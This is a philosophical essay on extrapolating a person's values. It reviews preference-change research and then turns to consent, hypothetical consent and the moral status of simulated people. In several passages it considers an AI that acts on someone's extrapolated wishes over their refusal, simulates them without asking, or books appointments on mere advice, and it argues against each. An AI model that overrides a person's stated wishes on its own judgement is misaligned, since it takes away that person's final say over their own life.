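In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm had women rate household appliances, choose one of two to keep, and then rate the appliances again. They rated the chosen appliance higher than before and the rejected one lower. For half a century psychologists took results like this as evidence that choosing changes what people like. If they were right, an AI that makes a model of Leila choose between two futures she values equally will partly cause the preference it then records.

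Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, pointed out that the usual experiment would show ratings moving apart after a choice even if nobody's preferences changed, because ratings are imprecise. Suppose Leila rates two posters 6 each, but actually likes the Monet at 7 and the Van Gogh at 5. Offered a choice, she will probably take the Monet, because she likes it more. If her second ratings are more accurate, she gives the Monet a 7 and the Van Gogh a 5. The two-point gap appears because the second ratings reflect a preference she already had before she chose.

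One remedy is to have a comparison group rate everything twice before choosing. Any gap that opens up between that group's first and second ratings must be due to imprecision, so only the extra gap among people who made their choice before the second rating counts as change. *Choice Changes Preferences, Not Merely Reflects Them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 studies with designs that avoid the problem, covering 2,191 participants, and found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations. So Chen and Risen were right about the flaw in the method, but the effect is real and moderate.

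Preference changes caused by making a choice can last for years. Sharot and colleagues (2012), in *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?*, asked people to choose between holiday destinations and had them rate the destinations again two and a half to three years later. The change was still there, and appeared only where people had made the choices themselves. The choices were hypothetical, so the change did not come from visiting the destinations.

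These experiments mostly concern options that people rate about the same. They are therefore a good guide to what happens when an AI forces a choice that Leila's values leave open, but they provide little evidence about whether forcing a choice could overturn something she feels strongly about.

### Defending an answer one never gave

Another way to avoid the problem of imprecise ratings is to convince people that they made a choice they didn't make. A false choice can't reveal an existing preference, so if people later come to like what they supposedly chose, their preferences have changed. Psychologists at Lund University in Sweden developed this method, and they call people's failure to notice that their choice was switched "choice blindness".

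In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) reversed some of the moral statements that people had just rated. They gave 160 people in a park a two-page questionnaire on a clipboard. About half rated general principles, such as whether society should put its citizens' welfare above their personal integrity, and the others rated current controversies, such as government surveillance of e-mail. When a participant folded the first page behind the clipboard, a slip of paper carrying some of the statements stuck to the back and exposed different statements underneath. Someone who had agreed that the state ought to forbid such surveillance would then see that mark beside the claim that the state ought to permit it. The experimenter asked the participant to read the statement aloud and explain their view.

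Participants failed to correct slightly more than half of the reversed answers, and 69% missed at least one of their two reversals. 53% of participants argued at least once for the opposite of their original view, according to the unanimous judgement of three raters who read transcripts of the explanations without knowing the original answers. People with stronger views on an issue noticed reversals more often, but nearly a third of reversed answers at the ends of the nine-point scale still went uncorrected. People who described their moral opinions as strong in general were no better at noticing reversals than anyone else.

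The experimenters explained the trick straight afterwards, so nobody knows whether those reversals would have lasted. But the experiment does show that a fluent, sincere defence of an opinion is weak evidence that the speaker held it five minutes earlier. If the evaluator at the end of a simulated history explains very well why she favours the trillion shrimp, an AI shouldn't treat that as a sign that the original Leila was inclined that way.

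Hall and colleagues suggest that people may have been more open to the other side of these moral questions than their marks on a scale implied. They resist concluding that an attitude someone fails to recognise was never a real attitude, because that would mean half the Swedish population had no views on the most prominent moral issues of the day. They would also rather not say that the questionnaire failed to measure people's views, since most survey research relies on instruments like it. Their suggestion seems plausible for a hard question such as surveillance. For an AI inferring values from such answers, it means that a definite mark on a scale may represent a much less definite attitude.

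#### Whether the change lasts

In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues used a tablet to ask 140 people at Lund how much they agreed with 12 political proposals, such as returning control of schools to the national government. The tablet then displayed four of the answers, having moved two of them to the other side of the scale. Half the participants only read out each answer and said what it meant, while the other half also gave reasons for it. All of them rated the same proposals again on paper a few minutes later, and once more about a week after that, before the researchers told them about the altered answers. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 232 new participants.

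In both experiments, people corrected about half of the altered answers. The table gives the average movement towards the false answer, in millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale, estimated from both experiments together.

| | Minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the false answer and read it out | 20 | 10 |
| Accepted the false answer and explained it | 30 | 20 |
| Corrected the false answer | 3 to 4 | about 2 |

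A week after accepting a false answer, people were still on the opposite side of the midpoint from their original position in 41% of cases in the first experiment and 47% in the second. For answers the tablet had not changed, the figures were 12% and 17%.

The top two rows need some caution because people chose which answers to accept. They tended to accept the false answer where they had been less confident of the true one. Chen and Risen's point also applies here, since someone whose first mark was careless would be more likely to accept the altered one and would probably have marked a different place the second time anyway. The tablet chose at random which answers to alter, so it is safer to compare all the altered answers, including those people corrected, with all the unaltered ones. On that comparison, the shift was about 13 millimetres after a few minutes and 5 after a week in the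 first experiment, and 12 and 7 in the second. These shifts are much smaller than those in the top two rows, but a single false statement about what someone had said still had an effect a week later.

The same caution applies to the effect of explaining. Among accepted answers, people who had explained the false position moved about 10 millimetres further than people who had not. Among all altered answers, the difference was about 3 millimetres, which could have been due to chance in either experiment. People who talked for longer about a false answer they had accepted did not move further. So it is fairly clear that believing one holds an opinion can help to produce it, but less clear how much arguing for the opinion adds.

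Participants who gave reasons for answers the tablet had not altered showed no such change in attitude, and neither did those who only read those answers aloud. This looks inconsistent with the poster experiment, in which giving reasons changed people's attitudes a lot. The difference is most likely due to the order of events, since the Virginia students gave their reasons before they rated anything, whereas the Swedish participants had already taken a position and could see it. Familiarity may matter too, because the Swedish proposals were prominent topics at the time. An AI that needed both Leila's verdict and her reasons would do better to ask for the verdict first.

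Strandberg and colleagues don't think their participants were irrational. People often learn what they think partly by noticing what they have said and done, and these participants had apparently reliable evidence that they had just endorsed a proposal. On this account, the tablet gave them a false belief about themselves, and their later answers were a compromise between that belief and what they remembered of their original view. The shift a few minutes later was about as large as it would be if they gave the two equal weight.

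A simulated history lasting years would contain thousands of occasions for this. The evaluator remembers what she concluded last month and takes it as evidence of what she values, so an answer the procedure forced her to give early on could become a premise for later ones. Armstrong's one-step hypotheticals avoid the problem by returning to the original person after each question. A clearer thinker might also be harder to mislead. In the second experiment, people who did better on a short test that rewards checking one's first guess corrected more of the false answers, but people who described themselves as politically engaged did not correct more.

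Preferences changed in this way do not always persist. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, studied the same phenomenon with choices between faces. Strandberg and colleagues report that the false choices changed people's preferences at first, but that the effect had disappeared a week later. People rarely have other opinions that depend on which of two strangers' faces they prefer, so perhaps little keeps such a new preference in place.

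### Argument about meat and a weekend of politics

All of these experiments take minutes, and several involve deception. Ethics teaching is closer to an extrapolation of Leila's values, because teachers present facts and arguments openly and let students make up their own minds.

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each student read an article, joined a 50-minute discussion and could watch a video. In a later questionnaire, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. The researchers also obtained campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students. Before the class, 52% of purchases of at least $4.99 in each group included meat. Afterwards,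 this fell to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group.

Receipts are much better evidence than a questionnaire, because a student buying lunch has little reason to please her philosophy teacher. But they don't show why she changed. She may have learned what happens on factory farms, or applied an objection to cruelty that she already had, as Leila's model did with shrimp. She may instead have picked up a new principle from the article, or just remembered the video while in the queue. The researchers say it is unclear which part of the teaching made the difference. To find out, someone would have to give one group the facts without the argument and another the argument without the facts, and ask students beforehand whether they accepted the principle.

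Such effects can outlast the term. *Low-Cost Climate-Change Informational Intervention Reduces Meat Consumption Among Students for 3 Years* (2023), by Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante, reports a randomised trial in which students who heard a talk on how meat affects the climate and health were still eating less meat three years later. The talk mainly supplied information, so a corrected belief is a more natural explanation here than in the ethics classes, and people have no particular reason to forget a fact after they go home.

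Group deliberation can change opinions much more. In September 2019, America in One Room brought more than 500 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend to discuss immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy. They read briefing papers presenting both sides, talked in small moderated groups, and questioned experts. Participants and a comparison group that stayed at home answered the same survey before and after the event. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports that Republicans and Democrats moved towards each other on many of the issues that had divided them most. Support for making undocumented immigrants go home before applying to return legally fell from 79% to 40% among Republicans, and support for giving every newborn child a government bond fell from 62% to 21% among Democrats.

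Many of those Republicans had probably agreed to a proposal they had heard of but not examined, and changed their answer once they knew what it would involve or had met people it would affect. This is more likely than half of them acquiring new basic values between Thursday and Sunday. If this explanation is right, the original 79% was a poor measure of their values, and the weekend brought their answers closer to what they cared about. But the weekend combined new facts with a civil atmosphere and the company of people from the other party, and the comparison group had none of these. The experiment can therefore show that the weekend as a whole changed minds, but not whether the facts alone would have done so. It also can't show whether opinion would have moved differently with other people in the room, which is a small, real example of the difficulty about "grown up farther together".

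### Fifteen minutes of homelessness

Virtual reality allows a crude test of whether people have to live a life to judge it. In *Building long-term empathy*, Herrera, Bailenson and colleagues (2018) wrote a story in which the participant loses her job, cannot pay the rent, moves into her car until the police impound it, and spends the night on a bus to stay warm. In their first study, 56 people read the story and imagined it happening to them. Another 61 experienced the same events in a headset, where they had to look around the car for their toothbrush and watch a man who might steal their backpack. Both versions took about 15 minutes, and participants answered further surveys two, four and eight weeks later.

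Immediately afterwards, the headset group reported somewhat more empathy and more distress than the reading group, but that difference didn't last. The two groups felt equally connected to homeless people, offered about the same amount of money to a shelter, and equally supported a local proposal for affordable housing. Yet 49 of 60 people in the headset group (82%) signed a petition for that proposal, compared with 35 of 57 (61%) in the reading group.

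Over the following weeks, the headset group also kept more favourable attitudes towards homeless people than the group that read the story. But attitudes declined in both groups after the first day, and the difference between them after eight weeks was about 0.3 points, while individuals typically varied by more than a point. Herrera and colleagues did not measure these attitudes beforehand, and everyone in the first study either used the headset or read the story. The study therefore can't show that virtual homelessness improved anyone's attitudes for eight weeks, only that the headset group's attitudes were slightly more favourable than the other group's at the end.

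A second study with 439 people added a version on an ordinary computer screen and a group that read facts and statistics about homelessness. All three groups who put themselves in a homeless person's place reported more empathy than the group that read the facts. The headset group again signed the petition more often than those who read the story or used the screen. The researchers took all these measurements on the day of the experiment, so the study replicated the finding about signatures but did not test whether the change in attitudes lasted.

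The reading and headset groups received the same story, so the difference in signatures is hard to explain by what they knew about evictions. The headset may have conveyed something about being homeless that words don't, as Sobel's premise would suggest. But it also upset people more, and someone who is upset may sign a petition when an hour later she would only have said she supported it. Participants signed straight after the experience, when they would have been most upset. Either way, reading did about as well as simulation on most measures, which gives some support to Chang's view that people can learn a good deal about an unfamiliar life from a description.

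People can also learn the wrong thing from a vivid simulation. Herrera and colleagues describe an experiment in which people listened to 15 minutes of intrusive voices and noises, meant to resemble schizophrenia, and came away with worse attitudes towards people who have it. In another, people who wore blindfolds felt more concern for blind people but also picked up misinformation and stereotypes. Wearing a blindfold for a few minutes is probably a fair imitation of first becoming blind, but a very bad one of being a blind person who has lived alone for twenty years and knows where everything is. A simulated history that ran for years could include the process of adapting to blindness, a real advantage over laboratory experiments, but only if its designers knew how people adapt.

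The lessons people take from a simulation can also be narrow. In *Virtual reality perspective-taking increases cognitive empathy for specific others*, van Loon, Bailenson and colleagues (2018) had 180 people play games for real money with a supposed partner. Beforehand, some spent a virtual day in the partner's life, some spent one in another person's life, and others did a neutral virtual activity. Only those who had experienced the partner's day became more inclined to take the partner's point of view. Leila's simulated years with one daughter may likewise teach the evaluator more about that daughter than about motherhood.

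### From a week to a lifetime

The longest treatment in any of these experiments was a weekend or a few hours of teaching, and the longest follow-up was about three years, whereas Yudkowsky's description of extrapolation involves a year of thought and fifty years of growing up. It would be a mistake to estimate the effects of this longer process by multiplying those found in the experiments. Wilson and colleagues mention a study in which people who analysed their reasons on four occasions changed their attitudes about as much as people who did so once. Most participants in these experiments were also students or other young adults, who may have less settled opinions than other people.

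Studies that follow people for decades suggest that attitudes change less in ordinary life than the laboratory results might imply. Strandberg and colleagues cite a large study by Sears and Funk in which party allegiance stayed the same over almost forty years and only a minority of people's specific political attitudes changed, mostly in small, consistent steps. A long simulation of an ordinary life might therefore leave many of Leila's values unchanged. But the people in that study had partly chosen their surroundings, their friends tended to share their views, and nobody made them reach a conclusion on a particular question, such as one about shrimp.

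Those surroundings may also be why so many of the short-term effects shrank. Strandberg and colleagues suggest that their participants moved back towards their original answers partly because of their other opinions and the influence of family, friends and familiar news, though fading memory could also explain it. The women in the poster experiment took their posters home, where no one asked them for reasons. In a simulated history, whoever writes the history also chooses the friends, the news and the home. If ten simulated years of philosophy change the answers Leila's model gives about shrimp, the simulation may lack the everyday influences that would reverse the change, and a temporary response might never fade as it did in the poster experiment. An AI could check for this by returning the model to something like Leila's actual life, with her sister, her job and her usual breakfast, and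 asking again after a few months.

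## Consent to being extrapolated

Leila asked an AI whether she would want a child if she understood the choice. She did not ask about shrimp, and nobody told her that the AI would put models of her through ten years of philosophy to get an answer. She agreed to be extrapolated for one purpose, without knowing most of what the procedure would involve, so the AI could not fully answer a complaint from her by citing that agreement. We have to examine each stage of the procedure separately to find out what she permitted.

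### Four permissions

Extrapolating Leila's values involves obtaining data about her, running a simulation, reading the result, and possibly acting on it. She could consent to any of these stages and refuse the next.

Suppose Leila lets an AI read ten years of her messages so that it can remind her of birthdays. The AI could also use them to build a model of her and infer her answers to questions that she never discussed with anyone. She had no reason to expect this when she shared them. If she changes her mind, the AI should delete both the messages and any model based on them, because a good model preserves much of what they revealed. Her sister's messages also contain a lot about Leila, and Leila can't withdraw those.

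Leila might be happy for the AI to know everything about her but still object to it simulating her divorce or her daughter's death. If she withdraws permission during a simulation, the AI can stop it but can't undo the years it has already run the model through. Leila can consent only for herself, so whether a conscious copy of her would also need to consent is a separate question.

She might also allow the simulation but not want to hear the result. Some people give blood for research into an inherited disease but ask not to be told whether they carry the gene. Leila might prefer not to know that most of her simulated selves who stayed with her partner were unhappy, or she might want to know but keep it from him. She can withdraw this permission until someone reads the result. After that, the AI can destroy its records, but she will still remember what she learned.

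Finally, learning that 560 of 1,000 simulated selves recommend having a child doesn't commit Leila to anything. If the AI then booked her a fertility clinic appointment, it would be treating advice as a decision. Withdrawing consent is often most useful at this stage because most plans have several steps and she can stop before the next one, although some steps can't be undone.

Permission for a later stage can cover the earlier ones. If Leila knows how simulations work and asks the AI to act on the result of one, she has also agreed to the simulation. But she can't give informed permission to act on a result she isn't allowed to examine. This is a problem for CEV, because Yudkowsky suspects that an AI would hurt people by arguing with them about their extrapolated wishes, or even by showing them its reasoning. He thinks people should work out their own philosophies. He may be right that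 someone who could look up her future conclusions would stop thinking for herself, but secrecy would keep her from checking what the AI was doing in her name.

### What someone would have agreed to

When nobody can ask a person for permission, people often appeal to hypothetical consent, meaning consent she has not given but would give under stated conditions. The usual example is an unconscious patient who needs a blood transfusion to survive. Doctors normally need a patient's consent for a transfusion, and she can't give it, but she would surely have agreed if awake.

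The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the best-known objection to relying on hypothetical consent in the 1970s. John Rawls had defended principles of justice by arguing that people would agree to them under fair conditions, and Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, not even a weak one. *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (Enoch, 2017) applies the same objection to consent. Water that would have been there in other circumstances doesn't relieve thirst. Similarly, giving consent is the exercise of a power, and an unconscious patient who would have consented hasn't exercised it.

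A second objection is that hypothetical consent does no work even when it seems relevant. Enoch sets it out in steps, which in the patient's case go roughly as follows:

1. The doctor may give the transfusion because the patient would have agreed.
2. She would have agreed because she wants to live.
3. If one thing holds because of a second, and the second because of a third, then the first holds because of the third.
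4. So the doctor may give the transfusion because the patient wants to live.
5. So the fact that she would have agreed plays no part in justifying it.

Enoch grants the first four steps but denies that the fifth follows. He compares hypothetical consent to solubility. Different physical structures might make a substance soluble in water, and if any of them would produce the same biological effect, solubility explains the effect better than one particular structure does. Similarly, the patient might have agreed because she feared death, felt a duty to her family, or wanted to finish a philosophy paper. If the doctor may treat her in all these cases, the important fact is that she would have agreed, whatever her reason.

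This reply works best when the condition is "if she had been awake" or "if she had known the facts". It is less convincing when the condition is "if she had been rational", because whoever applies it may already be deciding which reasons are good. If an AI claimed Leila's consent on the grounds that any rational person would agree, it might only be reporting that it thought the procedure was good for her.

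To answer Dworkin, Enoch asks why actual consent matters and whether hypothetical consent can serve the same purpose. He compares the first patient with two other unconscious patients. One would have refused the transfusion out of anxiety about needles, which he may regard as something to overcome. The other, a Christian Scientist, would have refused because, in the example, her faith forbids transfusions. Enoch thinks the doctor may treat the anxious patient. He isn't sure whether the doctor may treat the Christian Scientist, but he has no doubt that treating her is more troubling.

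Enoch explains this difference by arguing that the Christian Scientist's refusal comes from a deep commitment. She identifies with her faith and wants it to guide her, so treating her against it is an assault on her self. The anxious patient doesn't identify with his anxiety in this way. Rationality doesn't explain the difference, because we can suppose that neither patient would have refused if fully rational. Later regret doesn't explain it either, since we can suppose that the Christian Scientist would be glad to have survived.

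Enoch calls the concern in her case nonalienation, being able to live by the commitments one identifies with. He distinguishes it from sovereignty, having the final say. In his example of sovereignty, a daughter who worries about her father's health won't pass him the salt at dinner. The father understands the risk and insists. Salt has nothing to do with his deep commitments, but the decision is his, and she violates his autonomy if she still refuses.

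Hypothetical consent can sometimes satisfy the concern for nonalienation, but Enoch argues it can't satisfy the concern for sovereignty. Once the father has asked for the salt, what he would have asked for under other conditions is irrelevant. Dworkin's objection is therefore right about sovereignty. Enoch suggests that contracts are mostly about sovereignty too, which may be why the objection is so persuasive.

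### Which hypothetical Leila gets to agree

Suppose Leila is in a coma, and her doctors are considering extrapolating her values to find out how she would want them to treat her. If she has argued for years that nobody should let a machine speak for a person, her objection resembles the Christian Scientist's faith. If she merely finds the idea creepy and thinks her reaction is silly, her objection is more like the fear of needles. On Enoch's account, the first objection should count for much more than the second. Programs that predict patients' choices raise a simpler version of this problem.

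Part of CEV fits this account well. When CEV reduces Fred's hatred of Steve because Fred wishes he hated nobody, it filters out an attitude he doesn't identify with. But fifty years of growing up could also replace attitudes he does identify with. Enoch mentions a similar case, suggested by Sarah Moss, in which the unconscious Christian Scientist would have lost her faith if she had been awake. He isn't sure what to say about it, but his reasoning seems to favour respecting the faith, because the woman on the operating table still has it. If so, what Leila would say after changing deeply over fifty years is poor evidence of consent, and the doctors should ask what she would say if she simply woke up.

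Whether the AI asks Leila also matters. In an example that Enoch takes from Japa Pallikkathayil, a colleague would gladly lend you a book if you asked, but would resent your taking it without asking. Leila may feel the same about her simulated lives, so correctly predicting that she would say yes doesn't show that she would accept the AI running them without asking. When she is awake and available, the AI has no good reason to predict her answer instead of asking her.

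### Extrapolating someone to ask permission

Using hypothetical consent to justify an extrapolation is circular. Suppose the AI may extrapolate Leila only if a better-informed Leila would agree to it. To find out whether she would agree, the AI has to extrapolate her. If that extrapolation also needs her hypothetical consent, the AI has to run another to authorise it, and so on.

Yudkowsky recognises a related problem in defining wisdom. He says you can't ask "what definition of flongy you would choose if you were flongier", because the procedure would need the definition before it could begin. You can ask what definition of wisdom you would choose if you knew more, then ask the resulting self again. But somebody else has to choose the procedure for the first step, and the same is true of consent.

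The circle is less of a problem for actual consent. Patients agree to medical tests without knowing the results, and Leila could agree to an extrapolation after learning what data it would use, what it would simulate and who would see the verdict. She can understand these things without living through fifty simulated years. Her consent would still have limits, since nobody could tell her in advance what the procedure might reveal about her.

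If Leila can't say whether she consents to being simulated, the AI could start with a very small prediction. Her sister already predicts, without permission, that Leila would hate a surprise party, and nobody thinks this wrongs her. An AI that made a similar guess about whether Leila would object to being simulated would do her little harm, if any. Exempting small predictions from the need for consent avoids the circle of needing her consent to predict whether she would consent. The exemption doesn't justify simulating 1,000 lives to find out whether she minds being simulated.

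Under Yudkowsky's CEV proposal, if the AI predicts that people would not want a machine to predict them, it should stop early, visibly and harmlessly. More generally, if people's extrapolated wish is that nobody act on their extrapolated wishes, the system should replace itself with something they do want or shut down.

Whether shutting down prevents a wrong depends on what people object to. Someone who fears what the AI will do has little to complain about if it shuts down before acting. But someone who objects to being modelled at all has already been modelled, and the AI has learned at least one fact about her that she didn't want it to know. This is a bit like reading someone's diary to find out whether she would mind, and stopping at the page where she says she would. Stopping there is much better than reading on, but asking her would have been better. Shutting down respects her refusal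 to let the AI act, but it comes too late to respect a refusal to provide data or take part in a simulation.

### When Fred and his evaluator disagree

Suppose an AI proposes to extrapolate Fred and then act on the result in his life. Fred accepts or refuses now, and his evaluator accepts or refuses at the end of the simulated history. One possible rule is to follow Fred's present answer. Another is to follow the evaluator's, which is the CEV stopping rule applied to one person.

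| | The evaluator accepts | The evaluator refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Fred accepts now | Both rules: go ahead | Fred's answer: go ahead. Stopping rule: stop |
| Fred refuses now | Fred's answer: do not start. Stopping rule: go ahead | Fred's answer: do not start. Stopping rule: stop |

If Fred and his extrapolated self both refuse, neither rule lets the AI act. But under the stopping rule, the AI has to run the simulation to find out whether his extrapolated self refuses, even if Fred has told it not to.

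When Fred accepts a plan and his evaluator refuses it, Fred's consent allows the AI to act but doesn't oblige it to. If the evaluator warns that the plan would ruin Fred's marriage, the AI can pause, tell Fred, and ask whether he still wants to go ahead. Waiting does little harm unless the matter is urgent.

When Fred refuses and his evaluator accepts, the two rules conflict more seriously. Under Yudkowsky's rule for human helpers, Fred's refusal is final. Yudkowsky would not believe a politician who claimed to be following Fred's volition while Fred protested, although he notes that society makes dangerous exceptions, such as for parents and children. To show why a very powerful AI is different, he imagines a genie that explains to Fred why his wish is dangerous, is told to stop talking back, and grants the wish. If Fred dies, Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between killing him with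 a genie and shooting him.

This is a good reason for a genie not to grant every wish, and declining Fred's wish leaves him as he was. But the example doesn't support granting his evaluator's wish over his protests, which would change his life against his will. A superintelligence might lack the poor judgement and the urge to interfere that make Yudkowsky distrust human helpers. That would make it better at identifying Fred's deep commitments, but it wouldn't give it the right to decide for him, just as being right about her father's blood pressure doesn't give the daughter the right to withhold the salt.

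Some interventions against a person's stated wishes seem justified. Enoch describes someone about to step onto an unstable bridge who doesn't share a language with the person trying to warn him. Restraining him until the interpreter arrives may be permissible, because he would have changed his plans if he had known about the danger. But this justification no longer applies once someone can explain the danger, and an AI that can extrapolate Fred can presumably talk to him. If Fred still wants to cross after hearing that the bridge is unstable, the AI can no longer claim that he is merely missing a fact.

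The opposing view is that an extrapolated wish has no authority until the person willingly accepts it. The AI may tell Fred what it thinks he would want, and may even offer a bet, promising to compensate him if he tries its suggestion and prefers his old plan afterwards. This view protects Fred's final say, but it gives little guidance about infants or people in comas, who can't accept anything. It also needs limits on how the AI may persuade him, because an AI with an accurate model of Fred might know exactly which words would make him agree, and his acceptance means much less if the AI chose its words to get it.

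Another problem with the bet is that the Fred who decides whether the AI has won has already followed its suggestion.

### "You'll be glad I did it"

In *Transforming Others*, Howard (2015) examines parents who justify a decision by predicting that their child will later approve. Gerald Dworkin called this future-oriented consent and thought it could justify parents in restricting their children. It is a reasonable defence of making a child take piano lessons. But Howard also describes an old clown who said on French television that his father had broken his legs in childhood so that he would walk comically. The clown seemed grateful. Even if the father had correctly predicted this gratitude, he would not have been justified in breaking his son's legs.

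An intervention can cause the approval that is supposed to justify it. Rawls imagined a psychiatrist whose treatment makes a patient give up a philosophical belief and later endorse both her new belief and the treatment. He thought her endorsement was irrelevant to whether the treatment was justified. Howard thinks this goes too far, because every value has a cause, and a person may have good reasons for a value that someone else caused her to hold. Approval that the treatment simply implanted cannot justify it, but the patient may have developed new values over time that give her independent reasons to approve.

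Howard also distinguishes being pleased with an outcome from endorsing the decision that led to it. If a parent gambles a child's college fund on slot machines and quadruples it, the child may be delighted and still think it was a terrible decision. Leila could likewise be very happy in a life the AI chose for her and still think it had no right to simulate her without asking.

Howard proposes comparing the person's later attitudes under each option. Later approval helps to justify an action if she would reasonably be glad it happened and, had it not happened, would reasonably regret that. For a deaf baby whose parents are considering cochlear implants, the test doesn't settle the choice, because the child could grow up reasonably glad of either option. In the clown's case, the boy would also be glad either way. But if his father breaks his legs, his gladness may only be a way of coping with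 the few options he has left, which makes it unreliable. There is no similar reason to doubt his gladness at having unbroken legs.

Suppose the AI extrapolates Leila over her objections, moves her to her sister's town, and correctly predicts that she will be glad. Under Howard's test, it also has to consider how she would feel if it had left her alone. She would probably be glad of that too, since she would still be in the city with the values she has now, so her predicted approval wouldn't favour either course. Even if she would regret being left alone, the test assumes that the AI is entitled to decide for her. Howard concentrates on parents partly to set aside the question of who has that authority. The AI can't set that question aside, because Leila is an adult who has said no.

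### Consent to living through the simulation

The original person could also go through the simulated experience herself. Leila would put on equipment far better than today's headsets and live as a mother, perhaps for a few weeks.

In *Real moral problems in the use of virtual reality*, Ramirez and LaBarge (2018) propose the Equivalence Principle, which holds that if it would be wrong to let someone have an experience in reality, it would be wrong to let her have it in a "virtually real" setting, one that people treat as if it were real. In *Ecological and ethical issues in virtual reality research*, Ramirez (2019) argues that a simulation can produce virtually real experiences only if it closely reproduces both a person's point of view and a realistic situation. He also argues that the current standards for reviewing virtual reality studies are too lax.

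The 15-minute homelessness story that Herrera and colleagues used probably falls well short of this. Evicting volunteers from their homes to measure their empathy would be very wrong, but these volunteers knew they were wearing headsets and would soon go home. An extrapolation needs much more realism, because its purpose is to learn how Leila would respond to the actual experience. If she came to love a simulated daughter and the AI then switched the daughter off, she might grieve as though a child had died. Nobody may give a woman a child and take it away to learn about her values, so on this principle nobody may do it in a convincing simulation either.

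Leila's consent might change that judgement, but convincing simulations make consent hard to maintain. If she remembers throughout that the daughter is simulated, she may respond differently from a real mother. If the AI makes her forget, she can't withdraw, because she doesn't know she is in a simulation. She could agree beforehand to stop after three weeks or if her distress passed a certain level. But by then, having lived as a mother, she might beg to stay, and the AI would have to choose between her earlier instructions and her current wishes.

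*Ethical Issues with Simulating the Bridge Problem in VR* (Ramirez and LaBarge, 2020) raises a similar dilemma about simulating the choice of whether to push a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. Ramirez and LaBarge argue that a fully realistic simulation is practically impossible, and that if it were possible, it would be unethical to make or use. The same might be true of the most traumatic experiences in an extrapolation. If so, the AI would have to rely on testimony or on a model that feels nothing. The principle that it is wrong to simulate an experience that would be wrong to impose in reality is less helpful for ordinary experiences. Ramirez and LaBarge describe it as a heuristic, and it only rules things out. Parenthood is permissible in reality, but it doesn't follow that a simulated version is harmless.

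### Consent for all of humanity

CEV would extrapolate everyone alive, and more than eight billion people will not all agree to it. Infants cannot consent, many people would never hear of the plan, and some would refuse. If consent had to be unanimous, one refusal would stop the project. A majority vote could allow it to go ahead, but without the consent of the people who lost.

Letting each person opt out is more promising. But if Leila opts out and the AI leaves her wishes out of its calculations, it will still change the world she lives in, and she will have no say in how. She would also keep only some of her privacy, because her sister's data would reveal a lot about her. A fairer arrangement would let her refuse to be simulated and state her views directly, and the AI would give her statement as much weight as other people's extrapolated wishes. She might consider it unfair to compare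 her current opinions with other people's improved ones, but she would have chosen this arrangement.

A questioner whom Yudkowsky quotes in the 2004 essay worried that CEV could coerce individuals. Yudkowsky admitted that it could, and that if libertarianism is correct, he was wrong to design a system that allows coercion. But he thought that programmers who wrote guaranteed rights into the system would be imposing their own morality on everyone else. His main safeguard is the Last Judge, someone chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness who would look at the predicted outcome and could approve or reject it, but not edit it.

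The judge needs to be tolerant because even a good future would contain things that horrify people today. Yudkowsky points out that even most American abolitionists of 1800 would have been disgusted by the interracial marriages of 2000, and asks whether the past should have a veto over the future. The Last Judge might prevent a catastrophe, but the judge's approval would not be humanity's consent. Nobody would have elected the judge, and the AI would have collected the data and run the extrapolation before the judge saw the outcome.

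Hypothetical consent can't make up for the lack of actual consent. Enoch imagines a dictatorship that governs in line with everyone's deep commitments but gives them no say. He accepts that this match counts in its favour, but it is still a dictatorship, because political authority depends largely on who decides. An AI that perfectly carried out humanity's extrapolated wishes would have the same defect if nobody could overrule it.

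Yudkowsky's best reply is that he wants CEV to provide only "emergency first aid", with people voting directly once they are knowledgeable and wise enough. This makes humanity more like the unconscious patient, whom a doctor may treat without consent because she is in danger and can't answer. The comparison supports urgent measures that almost everyone would want, such as preventing human extinction. But humanity is awake, even if divided and poorly informed, and people can answer many questions for themselves. Under Yudkowsky's plan, the extrapolation would also determine when their direct votes should take over, so people's objections could be dismissed on the grounds that they weren't yet ready to decide. People could reduce this danger by voting, before the AI starts, on what it may do and when its authority will end.

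## What is owed to the simulated person

Before an AI extrapolates humanity's values, people could vote on what it may do, but the people it would simulate couldn't, because they wouldn't exist yet. If the 1,000 simulated Leilas are conscious, each has a life that can go well or badly for her, whatever the real Leila agreed to.

### How a prediction could be a person

In *Nonperson Predicates*, Yudkowsky explains the problem by comparing people with planets. Early astronomers predicted the planets' movements with systems of circles that looked nothing like the real solar system. Later astronomers inferred Neptune's existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, using models accurate enough that they had to calculate where a simplified Uranus would be from moment to moment. An AI that tries to predict Leila as accurately as possible may similarly end up with a model that works, step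 by step, much as she does. Asked whether it was conscious, the model would say yes for much the same reasons as Leila. Yudkowsky thinks such a model may be a person, though not necessarily the same person as Leila.

The answer "yes" proves little on its own, since a recording could give it too. The deciding factor is how closely the process behind the answer resembles the one in Leila. Arbital's *Mindcrime* adds that the resemblance may not have to be exact, because a model could treat parts of her mind abstractly and still compute the rest in enough detail to be conscious.

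Most predictions about people, such as a supermarket's forecast of its egg sales, don't require simulating anyone. Extrapolating Leila's values is riskier because it means predicting how she would respond to decades of experiences she has never had, and her past behaviour is a poor guide to that. Some of those experiences have to be hard, such as raising a very sick child, or the evaluator would know only the easy kind of motherhood. If Sobel is right that some lives have to be lived to be judged, an evaluator that felt nothing would lack the knowledge that the simulation was meant to provide, so the best argument for simulating Leila's life implies that somebody would experience it.

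### Whether a simulated person would be conscious

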